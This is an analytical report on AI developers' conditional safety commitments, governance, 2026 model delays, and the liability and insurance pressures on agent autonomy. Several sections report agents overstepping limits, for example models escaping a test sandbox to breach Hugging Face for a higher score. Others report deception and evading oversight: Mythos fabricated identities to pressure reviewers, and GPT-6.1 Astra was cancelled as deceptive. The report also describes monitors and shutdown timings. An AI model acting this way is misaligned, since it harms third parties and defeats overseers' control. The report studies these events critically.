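An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which competitors' behaviour creates a commitment.

| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has or will imminently have a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
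| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make the same strong argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard significantly reduces risk, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay in a close race with one careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. It also isn't committed to a delay when it lacks strong evidence about its rivals, which both promises to delay require. Those rivals keep their plans secret, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in.

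Anthropic can still choose to pause in other circumstances, as its policy has made clear since April, and it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A company can do more than its written commitments require, but outsiders can't count on that.

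The promises to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable". Anthropic uses the term for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. It considers the threshold met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI probably accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. In its example, developers normally triple both their computing power and its efficiency in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one, an 81-fold gain.

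The result can depend on very small differences in measurement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's August assessment and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

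Anthropic had narrowed the definition that same month, deciding not to count AI that merely kept overall progress steady while other sources of progress slowed down. On November 10 it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, although it didn't think its newest released model had crossed it. This early declaration makes it unlikely that Anthropic changed the definition to avoid reaching the threshold, as a critic might suspect.

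Zinner also compared successive versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. A rule that takes effect at a threshold can't slow a company that notices late that it has crossed it. Anthropic partly addresses this by counting expected progress.

Reaching the threshold commits Anthropic to a delay only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that all the close ones are careful. With or without that evidence, reaching the threshold triggers safeguards from the company's own list, such as keeping central logs of all critical AI development and searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems.

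### Does a conditional promise influence anyone?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks competition can also spread good practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic leads, although he admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

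This argument is hard to reconcile with the change to the policy. If rivals copy Anthropic's practices, an unconditional promise to pause might have set a good example for them. A promise that applies only when others are careful gives them less to follow. GovAI points out that developers' frameworks have also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a weaker policy could lower the standard that lawmakers expect all developers to meet.

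In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too, and that the safety practices it wants them to copy are "still woefully inadequate". Since Amodei accepts that a company in second place can also set an example, Mowshowitz doesn't think the extra influence of being first is worth the extra speed. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage.

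The disagreement depends on how much Anthropic's lead makes rivals safer and how much it speeds them up, and neither man measures either effect. Amodei's recruiting story is some evidence that the lead makes rivals safer, but it concerns practices that help a company hire. A long pause might attract recruits too, but a rival would have to give up far more to copy it.

Amodei's preferred solution is a US law that would require every developer to undergo risk assessments and outside testing, and would limit the pace of AI development. Anthropic also plans a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A law that binds every developer is consistent with the collective action argument, because it removes the advantage that careless developers gain. Supporting one would also suit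 a company that just didn't want to slow down alone.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI made its own exception public in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. When it revised its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, it announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions:

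- It must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its own requirements.
- It must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

These conditions constrain OpenAI less than they appear to. If a rival's safeguards stop 20% of attempts at misuse, OpenAI could weaken its own from stopping 99% to stopping 21% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk should prevent a cut that large, but it becomes easier to satisfy as the rival's safeguards get weaker, because people who can already misuse the rival's system gain less from misusing OpenAI's as well.

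OpenAI's clause nevertheless assigns the burden of proof better than Anthropic's appendix does. OpenAI's requirements stay as they are if it can't tell how careful a rival is, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply in that situation.

OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, so the 2025 clause is better evidence of how the company reasoned about rivals than of its full current rules.

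Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It recommended some of the safeguards to the industry collectively, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers adopted them. It also said that whether Google followed its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic made an argument close to this one a year later. The framework did not include OpenAI's specific conditions.

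Elon Musk's company xAI made a much weaker commitment in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. One of its criteria for releasing a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. With a limit that loose, a company has little need for an exception that lets it relax its standards when rivals are careless.

### Who can make Anthropic miss a revenue target?

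Anthropic's filing for its share sale describes the company as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of other people the company affects and with its stated mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. If safety and revenue conflicted, the law would let the directors give up profit for safety but wouldn't require them to put the mission first.

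In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's takeover of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. He says Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have weighed the public interest. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the "real test" will come when the public benefit becomes costly, and wonders whether competition from less restricted Chinese models will make US developers rethink their guardrails.

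The filing and the safety policy divide power as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it | Role of others |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a risk assessment is good enough to go ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | They inform the board and the Trust after approving it |
| Going ahead largely because other companies' AI poses the risk anyway | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must both approve the Risk Report |
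| Changing the safety policy | Board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose the change, and the Trust gives advice |
| Choosing most of the directors | The Trust | One seat needs additional approval |
| Most other shareholder votes | The founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes | Ordinary shareholders can't outvote them |

The Trust's members have no financial interest in the company, so they don't lose money if it misses a revenue target. They influence the company mainly through their power to replace most of the board. They must approve any decision to go ahead on the ground that others pose the risk anyway, but the board only has to consult them before rewriting the policy that requires this approval. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, and that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely.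 He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

Outside investors have much less power. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that shareholders who want to enforce the Trust's terms in court must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At Anthropic's recent valuation, a stake that large would probably cost tens of billions of dollars. This structure makes it hard for investors either to push Anthropic into a hasty release or to stop one.

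Sharma suggests testing a company's commitment by calculating what a 90-day delay would cost. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a delay. If it still lost a fifth of a quarter's revenue, that would be about $3.4 billion, or 2% of its cash, short-term investments and available credit. The company can clearly afford that, but it is less clear whether its managers would accept the loss just after the shares started trading.

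The filing warns investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz finds its treatment of those risks brief and thinks Anthropic is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. Slowing that research down for safety would therefore be a commercial risk for Anthropic.

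### Rivalry or weak returns?

The policies offer a fairly direct way to distinguish the need for money from pressure from rivals. A company relaxing its rules because it needed money would want an exception that applied even without close competitors. In its appendix, Anthropic promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and makes no exception for lost revenue, but the promise lapses when a competitor catches up.

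Google is far richer than Anthropic or OpenAI and does not need AI revenue to survive, yet it made its own safeguards depend on what others do. Weak returns are also a poor explanation for the timing of Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026, when its revenue was growing very fast.

A weakness of this evidence is that the companies chose the wording. A developer that loosened its safety rules to reassure investors would be unlikely to say so, because blaming a careless competitor sounds more responsible. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is ahead also does little to constrain it if it never expects to have a clear lead.

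The texts also mention money, as something that competes with safety work. Anthropic says it publishes safety goals partly because they can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom. But both remarks describe the ordinary wish to earn more, which thriving companies have too. The texts are good evidence that developers expect rivalry to weaken their safeguards, but they contain almost no evidence about weak returns.

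### What the policies leave out

Even a strict safety policy would do little to limit most of the autonomy companies give agents. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or to the stability of global systems. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that destroyed $1 million worth of records at each of 1,000 companies would do $1 billion of damage, far below OpenAI's financial threshold.

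These policies therefore don't cover the deleted files on Matt Shumer's Mac or an agent that spends a customer's money without permission. For risks that aren't catastrophic, Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule on when an agent must ask before deleting a file or making a payment.

The closest category in Anthropic's policy covers AI systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and could act on their own in ways that make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The company thinks this applies mainly inside AI developers, where an agent might tamper with the training of its successors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) therefore gives close attention to monitoring and isolating the agents its own staff use, and treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as comparatively unlikely. Some of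 these safeguards would also catch ordinary mistakes, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to provide them to customers.

OpenAI used to pay more direct attention to autonomy. Its first framework, in 2023, tracked model autonomy as one of four risks. The 2025 revision still tracked AI self-improvement but moved long-range autonomy to a list of areas for further research. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down. This too concerns losing control of powerful AI rather than a careless purchase by an agent.

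How often an agent asks for approval is a product decision, which developers can change without revising their safety policies. Anthropic didn't need to revise its Responsible Scaling Policy when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August. If a rival wins customers by interrupting them less, other developers can follow without invoking an exception or telling the public that they have lowered a requirement.

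## When safety and release plans conflicted, which won?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models because of safety concerns, and OpenAI cancelled one. Most of the delays lasted weeks, and OpenAI's began only after its agents had broken into another company's systems. There is more evidence of haste from before that break-in, but little of it suggests that revenue was the reason.

Companies announce when they delay a release for safety, because it makes them look responsible. Outsiders usually learn about rushed releases from incidents, leaks and people who resign. The public record may therefore make caution look more common than it is.

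| When | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities | No break-in that it had yet disclosed |
| July to August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face breach |
| August | OpenAI delayed its Astra model by some weeks | The same breach, and signs of dangerous hacking abilities |
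| September | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A series of incidents |
| September | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in its own tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks | No incident, according to its chief executive |

### Testing in days instead of months

In 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One GPT-4 tester said that testers discovered some dangerous abilities only two months into their work.

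OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Automation helps with the thousands of trials the rule of three requires, because software can run them overnight. It helps less with kinds of failure nobody has thought of yet, and a tester who has only a week has little time to think of them.

The newspaper attributed the shorter tests to pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. This is one of the few cases in which anyone close to the work has tied weaker safety checks to commercial pressure. But nothing in the account suggests that OpenAI cut testing because of disappointing revenue.

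### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

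OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure everything they could do. That is reasonable, since a model that refuses every dangerous request reveals little about its abilities. But it leaves only isolation and monitoring to guard against a breach, and in July both were inadequate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened.

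OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't monitored every run in which its models used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused on the runs it considered riskiest, such as those of internal coding agents and the training of its most advanced models.

Customers' agents seem to have had better protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from later tests that the safeguards on the company's products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, this case is a poor fit for the claim about weak returns, because we would expect a company desperate for sales to cut corners on what it sells.

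Commercial pressure could still have affected the research. Customers never see research runs, and monitoring them uses computing power that could go towards the next model. But no published document shows that OpenAI left runs unmonitored to save money. It may instead have misjudged which runs were dangerous.

### Other break-ins

Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of some of its tests. Between July 30 and September 9, it disclosed four incidents in which its models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration that connected the tests to the internet. The models' instructions described everything around them as a simulation, but Anthropic didn't excuse the models for this reason, because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

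Meta disclosed a similar break-in by a model it was developing, and blamed a misconfiguration by an outside testing company. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos invented online identities to pressure people into approving harmful changes to a piece of software. Because the agent targeted the reviewers themselves, a rule requiring their approval would protect people only if the reviewers recognised the pressure.

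Misconfigurations are more likely when a team is short of time, but they happen in unhurried organisations too. To tell whether time pressure contributed here, an outsider would need to know what deadlines the testers had and whether anyone had asked for more time to check the setup. Investigators obtained this sort of evidence about Boeing, but nobody has published it about these tests.

An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A three-month delay could mean that a company kept quiet to protect its reputation, as Cruise did with its video, or that it was slow to notice, as OpenAI was with Hugging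 Face.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May and June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). During a training task that involved searching, one agent got around OpenAI's limits on internet access and exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

Several of the worst incidents therefore arose in training or testing rather than in products. They show that developers gave agents too much access for the safeguards in place. They are much weaker evidence that developers sold customers too much autonomy, which the claim about disappointing returns is mostly about. GPT-5.6 Sol's deletion of files on Matt Shumer's Mac fits that claim better, although Shumer had chosen the loose settings himself.

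### What the August slowdown cost

Once OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face incident, it quickly stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the runs resume one by one under tighter controls. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and as of August 18 a significant number of other research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

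Political pressure doesn't explain the first pause well. By July 30, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said that the breach forced the company to pause training, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) appeared on August 7. Senator Bernie Sanders didn't send his letter to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta until August 10, when he told them the Senate would act if they didn't. OpenAI announced its slowdown eight days later, and TechSpot questions how much the threat influenced that decision. Sanders may have affected what OpenAI announced, or how long it kept its largest run on hold. Other politicians had reacted before him, introducing a bill in Congress in July on shutting down AI models.

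OpenAI restarted the paused run on August 28, ten days after the announcement, and says its new safety and security requirements were in place by then. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

The new monitoring will cost OpenAI more in the long run than a two-week pause. It applies to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the checks need roughly 20% as much computing as the work they monitor, so a cluster that could do 120 hours of work without monitoring can do 100 hours with it, a loss of about 17%. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), a spokesperson said OpenAI wouldn't pass this cost directly to customers. It therefore has to come out of research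 speed or profit.

OpenAI was in a good position to accept the delay. Codex was growing fast that summer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a new model, and pausing a training run may even free computing for paying users.

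OpenAI's main public decision in this period was to slow down, soon after the June report that it had missed some of its targets. It had a gap in its monitoring that summer, but nothing published shows that the gap opened or widened after the shortfall.

### How Astra reached customers

OpenAI said on August 7 that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, and confirmed this on September 1. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In the September 1 announcement, OpenAI also judged its safeguards good enough for release, and it put Astra on sale within days.

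A spokesperson told Fortune that the breach and the extra safety work had delayed the model by "a certain number of weeks". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the delay may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

OpenAI also restricted what the product could do by itself. A monitor checks Astra's reasoning and actions, and can interrupt a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the agent may then wait for the user to review the action, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks.

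When OpenAI interrupts long tasks, it loses revenue under metered pricing and irritates the customers who rely on its agents most. This is a fairly clear case of a developer accepting less autonomy at some commercial cost. OpenAI plans to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which could mean making the monitor more accurate or more permissive, and customers would find it hard to tell which.

The breach also led OpenAI to test whether a model given an extremely hard or impossible task would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did. Sol had been on sale for weeks by the time of that result, and OpenAI should ideally have run these tests earlier.

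The 56% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use, because OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards against hacking. Astra's result of zero doesn't prove that it is safe, either. Even 100 tests without an attempt would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, by the rule of three.

### The model OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. On September 28, the company confirmed that it wouldn't release the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back.

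OpenAI gave up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer was hurt, because its tests didn't support the degree of autonomy that was the model's selling point. Of the decisions in this record, this one bears most directly on the safety margin. OpenAI confirmed it only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, so it doesn't look like a publicity exercise, although companies do sometimes leak flattering news.

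The decision also kept a promise OpenAI had made less than three weeks earlier. On September 9, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open* that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard.

Still, cancelling was easier for OpenAI than it might have been. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of the month and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before, so it had plenty of new products to sell. It was also under close scrutiny after a summer of incidents. Even a company that cared only about profit might have cancelled the agent, because a deceptive agent is a bad product.

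Altman has given a partly commercial reason for caution. In mid-September he said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in US developers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). A company's restraint therefore doesn't prove that it has put safety ahead of money.

OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later said this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). They want developers to agree on common standards. As in the safety policies, their complaint is about losing ground to rivals rather than missing revenue targets.

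OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), so customers probably waited only weeks longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have fixed the problems quickly, or it may have become less strict.

OpenAI's publications about its procedures suggest that it is becoming stricter. On September 28, the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use inside the company and release to customers. These are procedures rather than test results, though, and a bad model can still pass a strict process.

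One of the November safeguards can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), but the order itself may take much longer to arrive. In August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity surfacing in its monitoring, and gave staff another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the work. An agent could do a lot of damage in that hour. OpenAI now also stops a training job automatically, without waiting for a person, if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

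### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei says no security incident or credible fear of one prompted the delay. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

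Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half of its lead. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it to help develop more capable ones.

The timing is evidence against the claim about weak returns. Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed sharply in the third quarter, and Amodei revealed the delay less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading. A developer anxious to please new investors would more likely have sped up. But Anthropic couldn't have sold the delayed model for some time anyway, so most of the cost will come later. The pause on general releases that Eadicicco reported in the same month could reduce Anthropic's revenue sooner.

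The delay also doesn't seem entirely spontaneous. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That confidence looks misplaced, because the following month Anthropic itself judged its models' behaviour in the four break-ins to be misaligned. By November the company had also spent weeks publicly arguing for slower development, so it would have looked hypocritical if it hadn't slowed down at all.

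The earlier release of Mythos is better evidence that Anthropic can be careful without a scandal. In June it released a safer version of the model, and its head of product management described the company as "deliberately more conservative". This was before Anthropic had disclosed any of the break-ins. (OpenAI's caution that month came partly from outside. The US government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.)

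Amodei writes that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't see the sales a company gave up.

### What staff say about the motive

Two resignations in the autumn drew attention to how the companies make these decisions. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, speaking for himself and not the company, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. His estimate supports part of Coxon's warning.

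David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's reply, but Robinson was in a good position to see how the company treated everyday safety work that newspapers didn't report.

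A shortage of money could cause both irresponsibility and a broken culture, but so could rivalry or a sincere belief that the models are safe enough. Neither charge includes an example of a release that went ahead because the company needed revenue.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks fear executives will choose profits over safety. The article draws on more than two dozen sources, so this is unlikely to be one person's grievance. But they are predicting a decision about unreleased models, and nobody in the article says executives have already made it.

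OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports this last point, because agents in an internal test caused it. Cancelling a launch protects a developer's customers, but if its own researchers still get the model, outsiders depend on the developer's internal safeguards.

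## What pushes firms to keep wider margins?

Companies also have reasons to be careful that don't depend on goodwill. Courts can make them pay for harm, insurers can charge them more, customers can leave and governments can fine them. Some of these pressures apply to agents' everyday mistakes, while others matter only for catastrophes.

### Who pays when an agent causes a loss?

In the $10 task example, a firm gained from keeping its reviewers only if it bore more than 75% of the harm from mistakes. Liability law can raise that share by making the firm compensate victims.

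In the best-known case so far, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, and the airline denied responsibility for the answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that defence and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but a firm that is held responsible for its chatbot's answers will also struggle to avoid responsibility when its agent makes a wrong payment.

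Court-ordered compensation gives firms little reason to keep wider margins if most victims never sue. If one wronged customer in ten sues and wins, the company pays for only a tenth of the harm.

An adopter can try to recover its losses from the developer, but software contracts often cap what the seller owes, for example at one year's fees. Under such a cap, if an agent that costs $100,000 a year destroys $2 million worth of the adopter's records, the adopter can recover at most 5% of the loss. The adopter therefore has a strong reason to supervise the agent, while the developer, which chooses the default settings for everyone, has a much weaker one. This is partly reasonable, because the adopter knows which records matter and can back them up, but the adopter can't fix a flaw in the model.

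Individuals can also have to cover losses. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It brings software under no-fault liability for the first time, according to Wolf Theiss' *Software, digital products and AI*, so someone injured by a defective agent won't have to prove that its maker was careless. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and it can't use a contract to escape the victim's claim. A firm that only uses AI internally probably doesn't count as a manufacturer, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small businesses.

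Victims must still show that a defect harmed them, but Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that courts can presume the defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Courts can also order companies to disclose evidence. This should especially help victims of AI agents, because outsiders can rarely explain why a model did something.

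A manufacturer can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at release, although Finland doesn't allow this defence. The defence shouldn't help a developer that skipped a test others knew how to run, so it gives developers a reason to keep up with the best testing methods.

The directive covers injuries, psychological harm, damaged property and lost private data, but not lost money. If a defective agent deletes someone's family photos, its maker may have to pay. If the agent deletes a company's customer database or pays the wrong account, the victim has to rely on another law.

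Many countries are late adopting the rules. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany then published its law on October 27. Austria still had no government bill before parliament on December 4, according to Januschewsky. An EU directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law adopts it, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the old rules in the meantime.

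Agents already on sale may soon come under the EU's new product liability rules. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under these rules, and developers update their agents often. Manufacturers can also be liable for faulty updates, or for failing to provide security updates, while they still control the software.

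The directive probably wouldn't cover the breach at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents were in an internal test and not on the market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how such incidents have intensified a debate about who should answer for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new ones, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

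It is too early to know whether the directive will change how much autonomy companies give agents. Trout cites research from other industries in which greater liability sometimes had little or no effect on product safety. He argues that this is because customers already punish bad products, and he expects liability to matter more when the victims are strangers rather than customers.

### Can insurers make firms more careful?

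A firm that expects its insurer to pay has less reason to prevent accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. But the insurer has its own money at stake, so it may inspect the firm, charge it more for carelessness or refuse to cover it.

The firm described earlier had no financial reason to spend $2 million a year on a safeguard against a 1% yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage, because it had only $50 million to lose. If the law required it to insure the full $500 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $5 million a year to break even. The safeguard could reduce that premium to almost nothing, so buying it would save the firm about $3 million a year. But if the insurer couldn't tell whether the safeguard worked, the premium would be the same either way, and the firm would have no financial reason to buy it.

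Insurers in some industries do inspect the firms they cover. American Nuclear Insurers, according to Trout, employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and adjusts premiums according to the results. A small market for insuring AI agents is developing. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, ties its cover to an audit of the agent, using a standard that includes testing. In November the insurer Cowbell announced a separate policy for US businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

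Meanwhile, Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through ordinary business policies, including general and professional liability insurance. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

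An exclusion could make an adopter more careful, because it puts the whole loss back on the adopter. This works only if the adopter knows about it, and Lucas writes that most brokers' clients haven't checked. Many other policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). Courts tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so an adopter may be covered by an insurer that has never asked what the adopter's agents can do. In that case, neither the threat of an uninsured loss nor the insurer's scrutiny would push the adopter to be careful.

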